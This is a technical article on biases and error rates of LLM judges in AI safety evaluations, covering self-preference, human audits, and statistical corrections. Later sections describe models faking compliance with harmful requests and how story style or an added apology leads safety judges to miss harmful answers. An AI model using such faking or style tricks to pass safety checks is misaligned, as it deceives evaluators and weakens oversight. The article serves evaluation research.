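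The same trade-off exists for A and B. If the judge's false-positive rate on B is 4%, the expected gap is 0.74 points, a quarter of the true gap but in the right direction. With 100,000 prompts per model, the judge would almost always get the order right, while a test with 100 perfect human labels per model would get it wrong about one time in five. The biased judge is therefore the better choice for ranking here.

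With a false-positive rate of 6%, the answer depends on whether the testers want to know the size of the gap or which model is better. On a very large test, the judge's estimate of the gap is off by 4.16 points (the family shift of 3.80 plus 0.36 from the shrinkage). An estimate from perfect human labels would typically be off by more than that if there were fewer than about 70 labels per model. Yet 70 labels per model would put the models in the right order about three times out of four, while the judge would almost never do so. Testers can't tell from the judge's verdicts alone whether the false-positive rate is 4% or 6%.

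Errors can also cancel by luck. If the judge's false-positive rate on B were 1.6%, the family shift would exactly offset the shrinkage and the measured gap would be 3 points. Fiedler reports two such cancellations in comparisons of a Gemma and a Qwen model on exam questions. In one, on law questions, the models were right 33.4% and 30.8% of the time, but Mistral Large, as the judge, scored them at 72.3% and 69.8%. Both scores are about 39 points too high, yet the measured gap of 2.5 points is almost identical to the true gap of 2.6.

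The agreement is weak evidence that the judge is accurate. Its J was only 0.14 on one model and 0.18 on the other, so uniform error of that size would have shrunk the gap to less than half a point. Differing error rates or chance must account for the rest of the measured gap. On engineering questions, the same judge accepted 36% of the Gemma model's wrong answers but only 20% of the Qwen model's, and turned a true gap of 1.2 points into a measured gap of 9.3. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the measured gap was 1.2 points, again because two large errors happened to match, so nobody could have known in advance which judge to trust.

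A family shift can also distort a large gap without reversing it. In the translation data of von Däniken and colleagues, human raters scored the best system 4.47 points above the worst. The metric underrated the best system and overrated the worst, which reduced the gap to 1.66 points on the converted scale, but the best system still finished far ahead. Similarly, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cites a 2026 result by Brocai and Becker on text ranking, in which disagreements were concentrated on pairs of nearly equal quality and so had a limited effect on the overall ranking.

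Testers often care most about the close pairs, though, because a glance at the answers won't settle those comparisons. If Gemini, Grok and Kimi were equally safe in the child-safety test, with a true rate of about a third, a difference of roughly 2.5 points in the judges' false-positive rate could produce the whole spread in their flagged rates, which are also about a third.

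## Finding family-correlated error by comparing judges

Testers can look for a family shift without human labels by having several judges grade the same answers. If one judge is unusually lenient towards one family, it will score only that family higher than the other judges do. This method can't detect an error that all the judges make.

### Splitting a score into four parts

Suppose a judge from family A and a judge from family B each grade one model from both families, with these flagged rates:

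| | Model A | Model B | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from family A | 12% | 18% | 15% |
| Judge from family B | 20% | 16% | 18% |
| Model's average | 16% | 17% | 16.5% |

Each rate is the sum of four parts:

flagged rate = overall mean + judge strictness + model quality + interaction

The overall mean is 16.5%. A judge's strictness is its average minus that mean, which is −1.5 points for the first judge and +1.5 for the second. A model's quality is its average minus the same mean, which is −0.5 points for A and +0.5 for B. When the first judge grades model A, the expected rate from these three parts is 16.5 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 14.5%. The actual rate is 12%, and the remaining −2.5 points are the interaction.

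A judge's strictness affects the scores of every model it grades, and score differences between models can reflect real differences in quality. Only the interaction, the part of a score that depends on which judge grades which family, is evidence of family preference.

Two judges aren't enough to show which one is wrong. All four interactions in the table are 2.5 points in size, so the first judge's flag rate for A could be 10 points too low, the second judge's rate for B could be 10 points too low, or each could be off by 5. Adding more judges would show which one differs from the rest, but that judge may be the accurate one.

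An interaction can also appear without family-correlated error. A judge with uniform error multiplies every gap by its J, so two judges with J of 0.9 and 0.6 would turn a true gap of 10 points into gaps of 9 and 6, and the additive formula would count the difference as interaction. Uniform error can't explain the table above, because two judges with uniform error and positive J would rank the models in the same order. With three or more models, plotting one judge's flagged rates against the other's provides another check. If both judges have uniform error, the points fall on a straight line, apart from chance. A family that lies well off the line suggests family-correlated error in at least one judge.

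### Four judges and four families

In September 2026, Awuni and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on four families of models whose weights anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each judge chose the better of two answers to a general chat prompt, so the study measured preference, not safety. Four judges compared six pairings of families on 194 prompts, in both orders of presentation, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own text.

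A judge's support for a family is the share of contests it awards to that family, counting a tie as half. One way to look for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, as the fourth column below does. The fifth column instead compares different judges' support for the same family.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Own family minus other families, same judge (points) | Own judge minus other judges, same family (points) |
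|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | 7.6 |

By the first method the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks fair. But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four, and the other judges liked them too. Yi's were the weakest, which hid the extra support from Yi's own judge. Because every contest hands out one point, each judge's support averages 50% across the four families, and the two comparisons reduce to

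same judge, different families: 4/3 × (quality + interaction)

same family, different judges: 4/3 × interaction

Quality drops out of the second line because all the judges are grading the same family. The first method's results correlated at 0.95 with a strength rating based on each family's wins, while the second method's correlated at −0.24. Four families are too few for a correlation to mean much, but the algebra holds for any number.

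The corrected lifts range from 3.4 to 8.4 points and average 6.7 (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Their direction is better established than their size. The average ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 alternative analyses, and leaving out the Qwen judge lowered it to 3.7.

Part of the lift may come from judges shrinking gaps by different amounts. The Gemma judge changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs when the answers swapped places, and the Qwen judge on 42.1%. The study scores these reversals as ties, which pulls support towards 50%. This makes the Gemma judge appear to favour Gemma's fairly weak answers, and the steadier Qwen judge appear to favour Qwen's strong ones. A rough calculation from the published reversal rates attributes about 1 of the 6.7 points to this effect, and about 2.5 of Qwen's 7.6.

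Awuni and colleagues also checked whether the favoured answers were better. Two researchers who didn't know which model wrote which answer agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and 248 of these had verdicts from all four judges. On those 248 pairs, adding the human verdict to a regression changed the same-family coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382. If the judges had just been recognising better answers, the coefficient should have shrunk. The human verdicts were noisy, though, so the check would have missed small differences in quality.

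Judges may favour their own family's answers because the text is more familiar to them. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the judges gave tokens from their own family about twice the probability they gave tokens from other families. When the regression included this measure, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The drop doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since something else could make an answer both predictable and appealing. If familiarity is the cause, a judge might also favour another developer's model that writes like its own family.

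Awuni and colleagues compare the average lift with the gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard of chat models. The median gap was 1.09 points, and the lift was larger than eight of the nine gaps. The leaderboard measures win rates, not support, so this doesn't show that any of those rankings is wrong. The lift is also for a single judge, and in a panel of four equally weighted judges, one judge with a lift of 6.7 points would move the average by about 1.7.

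### Estimating the interaction with a regression

In the UK AI Security Institute's framework, Dubois and colleagues estimate the same interaction for scores on a scale such as 1 to 10. They assume that each score reflects an underlying continuous value, which the scale cuts into bands. They model that value as an intercept plus terms for the grader, the model and each combination of the two. The regression is Bayesian, so it gives a credible interval, or range of plausible values, for every term. It also estimates the boundaries between the bands, which reduces distortion near the top and bottom of the scale.

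All the examples use simulated data, so they show testers how to run the analysis but aren't evidence that real judges are biased. In the example on self-preference, a fictional researcher has two automated graders and a person score two models. Dubois and colleagues base their main evidence of bias on comparing one grader's scores for its own model and the other model. This is the same-judge comparison that Awuni and colleagues warn about. The separate model term should absorb much of the true difference in quality, but the combination terms can absorb some of it too, because they aren't constrained to average to zero.

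The same regression can provide a safer contrast:

(grader A on model A − grader A on model B) − (grader B on model A − grader B on model B)

Strictness and quality both cancel in the contrast, however the regression divides them among its terms. In the table of flagged rates at the start of this section, the contrast is (12 − 18) − (20 − 16) = −10 points. Testers can use its credible interval to judge whether the two graders lean differently or the data are too sparse to tell.

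### Positive and null results

Other studies disagree about how common the preference is. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found it in the judges of their child-safety test. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found it in one of two judges that graded their own work on scientific tasks. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) found no material preference when judges graded replies to people in a suicide or self-harm crisis. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found none when models chose between human-written and model-written texts, but it cites a medical study by Philipp and colleagues that used physicians' judgments as a reference and found that judges favoured sibling models.

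| Study | Design | Preference tested | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | 3 judges, 5 models | Own model | Odds of an unsafe verdict about 30% lower |
| Brueckner and colleagues | 3 judges, 9 models | Own model | 0.83 and 0.11 points on a 0–10 scale |
| Philipp and colleagues | 9 judges, 5 models | Sibling models | 6.6 points (GPT) and 11.5 points (Gemma) |
| Rein and colleagues | 3 judges, 25 models | Own model | −0.9 to 1.2 percentage points |
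| Żatuchin | 5 models as both writers and judges | Own model | 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6) |

To look for bias, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues first checked whether each judge gave its own family a lower failure rate than other families, and saw no strong pattern. That check can miss a real preference. GPT-5.4 had by far the highest failure rate, so a GPT-5.4 judge could favour it and still rank it last. They then ran a regression with terms for the judge and the model, which gave a same-family coefficient of −0.350. An answer with a one-in-three chance of an unsafe verdict from a judge in another family would have about a 26% chance from a judge in its own.

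The reported p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹ probably overstates this evidence. The regression uses 7,489 verdicts, but they come from only 15 combinations of judge and model, and the paper reports no adjustment for verdicts that share a prompt or answer. In Żatuchin's study, counting every choice separately made the own-model preference look highly significant (z = 3.9), but a test on whole judge–model combinations gave p = 0.14. Results varied across combinations about four times as much as chance in the individual choices could explain.

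The preference has little effect on the child-safety ranking. Correcting for the estimated leniency would raise Claude Opus 4.6's failure rate from 7.0% to roughly 10%, still far below GPT-5.5's 21.7%. When Krishna-Kumar and colleagues recalculated the rates without the Opus judge, Opus remained among the models with the fewest failures.

In the scientific tasks, by contrast, one judge decided first place. These are the average scores of the top two models:

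| Judge | gpt-5.6-sol | claude-opus-5 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| grok-4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| qwen3.8-max | 8.20 | 8.29 |

Averaged over all three judges, gpt-5.6-sol, itself one of the judges, leads by 0.42 points, but the other two judges both put claude-opus-5 first. The difference of differences above, which is similar to the measure of self-preference Brueckner and colleagues used, is 0.83 points for gpt-5.6-sol, about twice its lead. gpt-5.6-sol also ranked gpt-5.6-luna, a model from its own family, second of nine, while the other judges ranked it fourth. No human scored any of this work, so gpt-5.6-sol may have correctly found faults in Claude's work that the other judges missed.

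Rein and colleagues fitted their three judges' scores with a strictness term for each judge and a quality term for each model. The Llama judge scored its own model much higher than the other judges did, but it was lenient with every model. After the fit accounted for this leniency, the judge's scores for its own model were slightly lower than expected. The own-model interactions were 1.2 points for the Claude judge, −0.9 for the Llama judge and −0.4 for the Gemini judge, all smaller in size than the typical interaction of about 1.6 points.

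They also rescored each model without the judge from its own developer. The panel decides by majority, so with two judges left both have to agree, and every model's score falls. Removing the Llama judge lowered the scores of models from developers outside the panel by 7.6 points. The top model, Muse Spark 1.2, comes from Meta, which also makes Llama. Its score fell by 6.9 points. If the Llama judge had been favouring it, its score should have fallen by more than the outside models' scores did.

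The positive and null results come from different judges doing different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. Even on identical tasks, gpt-5.6-sol favoured itself, while grok-4.5 barely did. Rein and colleagues also had judges check concrete criteria, such as whether a reply names a crisis line, which may reduce the influence of a judge's preferences. Such criteria can't eliminate same-family preference entirely, since Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues that found it in grading with rubrics.

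Finding no bias in how a judge scores its own model does not rule out family-correlated error. In the crisis test, the largest interaction was 5.8 points, between a judge and a model other than its own. Some of it may come from judges shrinking the gaps between models by different amounts, but some may be a real bias for or against that model.

### Which designs can detect what

The design of a study determines which kinds of preference it can find:

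| Design | What it can detect | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, several families | Differences in flagged rates | Whether they come from quality or preference |
| Two judges, two families | That the judges lean differently | Which judge is leaning |
| Several judges, one model per family | A judge that leans differently from the rest | Whether it favours its own text or its whole family |
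| Several judges and several models per family, with no judge grading itself | Preference for a family | Whether all the judges share an error |
| Scoring again without one judge | Whether that judge decides the ranking | Whether the remaining judges are right |

How much a null result rules out also depends on the smallest effect the study could detect. Żatuchin used data from an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. With 21,828 valid choices, the analysis had an 80% chance of detecting an own-model preference of 3.4 points. The null result is therefore good evidence against a preference of 10 points in those models, but little evidence against one of 2 or 3. The models all date from 2024 or earlier. Only two came from the same developer, so the experiment could hardly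 test for family preference.

More prompts are a poor way to improve such a study. For k models that each judge all the others and themselves, Żatuchin gives the standard error of the own-model preference as

√[(σ² + p(1 − p)/n)/(k − 1)]

where n is the number of choices per combination of judge and writer, p is the typical share of choices in favour of the model-written text, and σ² is the variation between combinations that remains however large n is. With five models and 200 choices per combination, the chance of detecting a preference of 5 points is 66%. Raising n to 3,000 increases it to 85%. Using eight models with 200 choices each does slightly better, at 86%, with far fewer choices in total. To find a family effect, testers should therefore add judges and models, including several from each developer.

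### What panels and family rules leave behind

A panel helps when its judges have different biases. If one of three equally weighted judges favours a family by 6 points and the others are neutral, the panel favours it by 2. But the panel's makeup can still affect which candidate wins. When Awuni and colleagues compared panels in which one judge shared a family with one candidate with a panel balanced across all four families, the winner differed in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of those differences may come from inconsistent judges. A panel consisting only of the Gemma judge changed 58.3% of the winners, largely because that judge tends to choose whichever answer comes first.

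A stricter rule is that no judge may grade its own family. This removes same-family preference, but it can introduce a new error if each model then faces a different set of judges. On the scientific tasks, the rule would remove gpt-5.6-sol's score for itself but keep its score for claude-opus-5. Because gpt-5.6-sol is the strictest judge on the panel, its own average would rise to 8.11 while claude-opus-5's stayed at 7.61, and its lead would grow from 0.42 points to 0.49. Removing gpt-5.6-sol as a judge of every model instead puts claude-opus-5 ahead by about 0.1 points. Testers who use the rule should therefore keep the same judges for all the models they compare, or correct for differences in the judges' strictness.

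Even a panel of outsiders can misread one family's style. If only one judge does so, the error shows up as an interaction. If every judge does so, it becomes part of the quality term:

flagged rate = overall mean + judge strictness + (true quality + shared error) + interaction

We can estimate only the sum in brackets from the judges' scores, not its separate terms. A shared error that added 5 percentage points to both judges' rates for model B in the first table would raise B's average from 17% to 22% and leave every interaction unchanged. The same numbers would appear if B really gave more unsafe answers.

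The experiment that Żatuchin reanalysed contains an example of a shared preference. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. The models chose GPT-3.5's descriptions 55% to 76% of the time, compared with 29% for people. A panel of these models would agree that both sets of descriptions were better than the human ones, though most people would disagree.

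For the same reason, agreement between panels offers limited reassurance. Rein and colleagues rescored all 25 models with a second panel that shared no judges with the first, and the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.996). This is strong evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on which of the two panels testers use, but it can't rule out an error common to both, which would take human labels to detect.

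## Judge error measured against human labels

If people label a sample of every model's answers, testers can measure a judge's error rates on each model directly, including errors that all judges share. Machine translation researchers had good data for this early on, because their yearly competitions include expert ratings of a dozen or more systems that translated the same texts.

### System dependence in machine translation

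Von Däniken and colleagues used ratings from the 2023 competition. Besides the combined curve that converts a metric's scores to the human rating scale, they fitted a separate curve for each system. If the metric means the same thing for every system, the curves coincide. If they differ, the combined curve overrates some systems and underrates others, by an amount called the expected deviation:

expected deviation = average rating from the combined curve − average human rating

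A metric's system dependence is its largest expected deviation minus its smallest. For XCOMET, the metric that agreed best with human raters that year, it was 1.996 − (−0.820) = 2.816 points across the 15 Chinese-to-English systems. Translations that XCOMET scored at 0.7 had an average human rating of −5.2 when they came from the best system, but −10.2 when they came from the worst, NLLB-Greedy. XCOMET ranked NLLB-Greedy 12th, while human raters ranked it 15th.

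Chance explains little of this spread. When von Däniken and colleagues repeatedly split one system's ratings into random halves and treated the halves as separate systems, XCOMET's largest spread was 0.68 points.

Uniform error could explain much more of the system dependence. A noisy metric flattens the combined curve, which pulls every system towards the average, so good systems look worse than they are and bad ones look better. If the metric is the human rating plus random noise that is equally large for every system, the system dependence is 1 − r² times the range of the systems' average human ratings, where r is the correlation between metric and ratings. XCOMET's r was 0.65 and the range was 4.47 points, which gives 2.6 points. A metric made of pure noise would have a system dependence of 4.47, even though it favours no system. Splitting one system's ratings can't reveal this effect,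 because both halves have the same average quality.

The reversals are better evidence that the metric's error differs between systems. Human raters put ONLINE-M 1.14 points ahead of NLLB-Greedy, but XCOMET's converted scores put it 0.33 points behind. Uniform noise of the kind just described would shrink the lead to about 0.5 points but wouldn't reverse it. The difference of about 0.8 points between that expected lead and XCOMET's result probably comes from error specific to the two systems.

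GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a language model to find translation errors, had a spread of 1.58 points, the smallest of any metric on the same systems. The small spread may mean it is fairer, or only that it is less noisy.

Earlier in the same line of work, von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, studied metrics that choose the better of two outputs. Their score is the change in the winning margin per mistake:

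Favi-Score = (metric's margin − human margin) / number of disagreements

The score runs from −2 to 2. Suppose that in 300 comparisons, people give each system 100 wins and call the rest ties. A metric that counts ten of the second system's wins as wins for the first has a score of 2 and creates a lead of 20. A metric that makes ten such mistakes in each direction has a score of 0 and creates no lead, despite making twice as many mistakes. A metric with a score of 0 always produces the same overall winner as the human labels.

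On English-to-German translations, the metric COMET-22 disfavoured one human reference translation in every pairing, although human raters had put it among the best. But the Favi-Score, like system dependence, also responds to uniform error. If people prefer one system by 60 wins to 40 and a metric reverses a tenth of each system's wins, the better system loses six and gains four, and the score is −0.4. Measuring s and f separately for each model avoids this confusion, because under uniform error each rate is the same for every model.

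### Human audits of safety judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and the HarmBench classifier as judges of answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 32B, Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 27B. People rated about 6,600 answers from 1 to 5 for compliance with a harmful request, and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares accuracy on a subset of 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless for every model and prompting method. With that balance, J is twice the accuracy minus one. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 45% for the Llama model and up to 58% for the larger Gemma model, which correspond to J values of about −0.10 and 0.16. Its verdicts on these answers therefore carried almost no information about either model.

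The 13-point difference is only modest evidence that the judge treats the two models differently. With 20 combinations of model and prompting method, there are about 137 answers for each, so the difference is about 2.2 standard errors. It was also picked as an example from many possible comparisons. The design can't separate the effect of model family from that of model size, because the smaller models' answers were slightly harder to grade, averaged over the judges, and Gemma was the only family with more than one model.

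Accuracy is low partly because people labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. That filter left out most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers: 900 harmless refusals that StrongREJECT passes and 100 answers that it flags, half of them harmful. A second judge that passes all the refusals and guesses on the rest is right half the time on the labelled answers. Its sensitivity over all 1,000 answers is 50% and its false-positive rate is 2.6%, so its J is 0.47.

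The filter also excluded from labelling any harmful answer that StrongREJECT passed, so the labels can't be used to estimate how often any judge misses harm across all of a model's answers. Selective labelling causes similar problems in other validation studies.

The paper's counts are inconsistent too. The team labelled 2,370 answers and hired people to label another 4,272. These add up to the 6,642 given in the abstract, but the introduction gives 6,442. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the data and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The percentages must be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The balanced subset is consistent with this, because it needs 1,373 harmful answers, nearly all of the 1,437. If so, people judged almost four in five of the answers StrongREJECT flagged to be harmless.

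Human labels reveal mistakes that comparing judges with each other would miss. On answers that all the other judges got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, used no such filter. They tested two ways of getting round models' safeguards and labelled every answer produced with one of the two. With that method, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B each answered the same 520 harmful requests. By the human labels, 22 of Llama 2's answers and 26 of Llama 3's were harmful. The published totals are enough to work out the error counts of two judges on each model:

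| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier: harmful answers flagged | 17 of 22 | 10 of 26 |
| HarmBench classifier: safe answers flagged | 6 of 498 | 0 of 494 |
| HarmBench classifier: flagged rate | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation: harmful answers flagged | 7 of 22 | 6 of 26 |
| OpenAI Moderation: safe answers flagged | 11 of 498 | 34 of 494 |
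| OpenAI Moderation: flagged rate | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer than Llama 2, and OpenAI Moderation made it look much less safe. Human labelers found little difference between the two models.

By the bias formula, with Llama 2 as the reference, the HarmBench classifier's family shift is 3.1 points in Llama 3's favour, nearly two-thirds of it from missed harms. Fourteen of the 16 harmful Llama 3 answers it missed responded to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation's shift is 4.0 points against Llama 3, all of it from false alarms. A simple phrase check classified 32 of its 34 false alarms on Llama 3 as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. OpenAI Moderation received only the answer, and a refusal that names the weapon can resemble dangerous text.

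Differences in false-positive rate affected the gap between the models more than differences in sensitivity did, because harm was rare. The HarmBench classifier's sensitivity differed by 39 percentage points between the models, which moved the gap by 1.9 points. OpenAI Moderation's false-positive rate differed by less than 5 points, which moved the gap by 4.4 points, though a small difference in sensitivity offset some of that.

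OpenAI Moderation's measured gap was still statistically significant after correcting for the number of judges tested (p = 0.03), but the HarmBench classifier's was not. The difference in the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity is stronger evidence (p is about 0.009, uncorrected), though it depends on only 48 harmful answers and one person's labels. Such large differences are not inevitable, since six of the eight judges scored the two models within a point of each other. GPT-4o with written criteria, the judge closest to the human labels, missed nine harmful answers and raised eight false alarms in 1,040 answers.

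Both graded models are Llamas, so these differences are between two releases in one family. Testers who measured the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity on Llama 2 and assumed it applied to the whole family would have been wrong about the next release.

### What benchmark teams check

Most benchmarks have too few human labels to measure judge error separately for each model. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) had 859 labelled answers from 12 systems. Their judge passed 16.4% of the hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. They warn that its errors may vary by system and therefore not cancel out when systems are compared. With about 72 labelled answers per system, an estimate of the judge's false-positive rate on one system would have a standard error of at least 6 percentage points, too large to detect most differences that could affect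 a ranking.

The overall error rates may not carry over to the benchmark either. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers, and a larger share of unsafe ones, must flag at least 37.9% of all answers. But on the benchmark, the judge flagged an average of 18.65% of answers to jailbreak prompts and 11.08% of answers to ordinary ones. Its false-positive rate must therefore have been much lower on the benchmark than on the labelled set, perhaps because the labelled set contained more borderline cases.

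Some teams test instead whether random mistakes could change their results. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark with prompts tailored to different countries, includes 1,000 simulations that randomly flip the judge's labels at rates based on observed disagreements. The rankings stayed close to the original, with average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. Random flips are much like uniform error, which should preserve the order on average anyway. The paper notes that the test doesn't rule out systematic bias.

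### Answer style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested how the style of an answer affects judges' verdicts. They had a language model rewrite 50 unsafe and 50 safe answers as bullet points, as stories and in a formal news tone, while keeping the content the same. Human labels of the new versions matched the original labels at least 99% of the time, so nearly all changes in the judges' verdicts came from style or other changes that people considered irrelevant to safety.

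Stories had the largest effect:

| Judge | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, story | False-positive rate, original | False-positive rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 88% | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 98% | 88% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96% | 98% | 12% | 18% |

The first three judges flagged fewer answers of both kinds when the answers read like stories, so a model family that often answers in narrative form would look safer than it is. Llama Guard 3 would make the same family look less safe.

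Suppose two models each have a true unsafe rate of 5%, but one writes in the original style and the other tells stories. At its error rates, the HarmBench classifier would flag 25.3% of the first model's answers and 16.5% of the second's. Llama Guard 3, also at its own error rates, would flag 16.2% and 22.0%. Most of the difference comes from false positives, although the study's best-known result is the 24-point rise in the share of unsafe answers that the HarmBench classifier missed.

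These figures are rough, because one answer changes a rate by 2 points. The rewriting also exaggerates the contrast, since no family writes every answer as a story. The milder styles had smaller effects on most judges. With bullet points, none of the eight error rates changed by more than 6 points. But the news tone doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses, from 12% to 24% of unsafe answers.

Adding a single sentence to an answer can also change a judge's verdict. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judges which of two answers was safer, using 2,303 pairs. They then added an apology to the start of every answer from one of the models, left the rest of the text unchanged, and measured the change in that model's win rate. The apology raised the win rate by 4 to 15 points with eight of the judges, and GPT-4 Turbo showed the largest increase. It lowered the win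 rate by 8 points with Command R and barely changed it with the other two judges.

Pairwise choices don't have a sensitivity or a false-positive rate, but if a judge with the same weakness graded answers one at a time, it would presumably miss more harm in those that apologise and then comply. Its sensitivity would be lower for a family that often answers this way, making the family look safer than it is. The effect would be smaller than in the experiment if the family apologised only sometimes. If GPT-4 Turbo's shift grew in proportion to the share of answers with an apology, a family that apologised before complying in 30% of its answers would gain about 4.5 points over one that never did.

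Other habits had smaller or opposite effects. Fake citations lowered a model's win rate by up to 8 points, and longer wording with the same meaning changed it by no more than 2. All 11 judges are from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 era, so the results may differ for newer judges.

Ordinary validation can miss these effects. As Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain, if most of the safe answers in a human-labelled set contain an apology, a judge can agree well with the labels just by looking for apologies. Its accuracy will then be much lower on a model family that apologises and complies anyway. Combining judges with opposite biases made the verdicts more robust but didn't remove the effects of apologies or answer order.

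### Harmful-sounding answers that are false

Some models respond to a dangerous request with instructions that look useful but don't work. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) gives an example in which QwQ-32B explains how to make two chemicals that don't exist. A judge that takes the answer at face value counts it as harmful. If human labelers mark an answer as harmful only when its information could help someone cause harm, the judge's label is a false positive. The judge's false-positive rate is then higher for models that often give fake answers, and those models look less safe than they are.

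Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and two models each give truly harmful answers to 5% of requests. The first model refuses the rest. The second refuses most of the rest but fakes an answer to 10% of all requests, and the judge flags 90% of the fakes. The judge's false-positive rate on the second model rises to about 11%, and it flags 15.2% of that model's responses, compared with 6.4% of the first model's.

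Panfilov and colleagues gave more than 80 models harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying and faking compliance. Many chose to fake, but GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. The choice also varied within families. For example, Grok 3 was honest, but Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 often faked. In the Gemini family, newer and larger models faked more often. Across all the models, faking was not reliably related to general capability, and the team found no clear cause in training or step-by-step reasoning. Testers therefore can't assume that a judge's false-positive rate on one model will hold for others in the same family.

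The multiple-choice test shows what models choose when offered the option, which may differ from what they do in ordinary safety tests. The team instructed the models to produce fakes to see whether judges could recognise them. All eight judges tested, including two designed to distinguish compliance from accurate information, gave high harm scores to at least some of the fakes. More capable models produced more convincing fakes. The original Llama Guard did best, but the team attributes this to its tendency to miss harm in general, so its lower scores don't show that it could tell real instructions from fake ones.

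Whether these verdicts are errors depends on what the human raters were asked to label. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would fail. Wan and colleagues used a similar rule for serious requests, such as those about weapons. Under these rules, a judge is right to flag a fake recipe, and the recipe counts toward the model's true unsafe rate. If the rule required the recipe to work, the same verdict would be a false positive. Changing the rule can therefore change both the true safety gap between two models and the judge's error rates on them.

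Human labels may be unreliable even when the rule is clear, because people without expert knowledge often can't tell whether a recipe would work. Panfilov and colleagues had more success with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. On three open-weight models instructed to fake answers to harmful requests, the probes marked more than 99% of those answers as dishonest, and fewer than 5% of ordinary answers. Probes need access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't use them on closed models without the developer's help.

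## Correcting scores with the judge's known error rates

Testers who know how often a judge misses unsafe answers and flags safe ones can calculate the true rate of unsafe answers from the flagged rate. Epidemiologists have done this with screening tests since 1978, when Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula. The Rogan-Gladen correction removes the distortion from uniform error, but it removes family-correlated error only if testers measure the judge's error rates separately for each model.

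### Inverting the flagged rate

A model's flagged rate is p = Jθ + f, so its true unsafe rate is

θ = (p − f)/J

Subtracting f removes the false alarms the judge would raise if every answer were safe, and dividing by J undoes the shrinkage. In the running example, s = 0.90 and f = 0.02 for both models, so the correction lowers A's flagged rate from 9.04% to 8% and B's from 6.40% to 5%. The gap returns to 3 points, and B now passes the 6% release threshold it had failed.

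Nobody knows s and f exactly, so testers estimate them:

1. Human raters label a calibration set, which the judge also grades.
2. Testers compare the judge's verdicts with the human labels to get s and f.
3. The judge grades the full test, and testers put p, s and f into the formula.
4. They calculate an interval that allows for chance in both the test and the calibration set.

Most of the uncertainty in a corrected rate can come from the estimated error rates. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of that variance comes from the estimate of the test's false-positive rate, which is based on 32 uninfected people,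 one of whom tested positive. With one more false positive among the 32, the estimated false-positive rate would have been 6.3% and the corrected rate would have been negative.

A negative corrected rate can arise by chance, but it can also mean that the error rates don't fit the data. For example, applying the error rates from Maple and colleagues' labelled set to their jailbreak results gives an unsafe rate of about −42%. Error rates measured on another model's outputs can also be wrong and still give a plausible result.

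### How precise the corrected rate is

If the test has n answers and the calibration set has m₀ safe and m₁ unsafe ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ²·s(1 − s)/m₁]/J²

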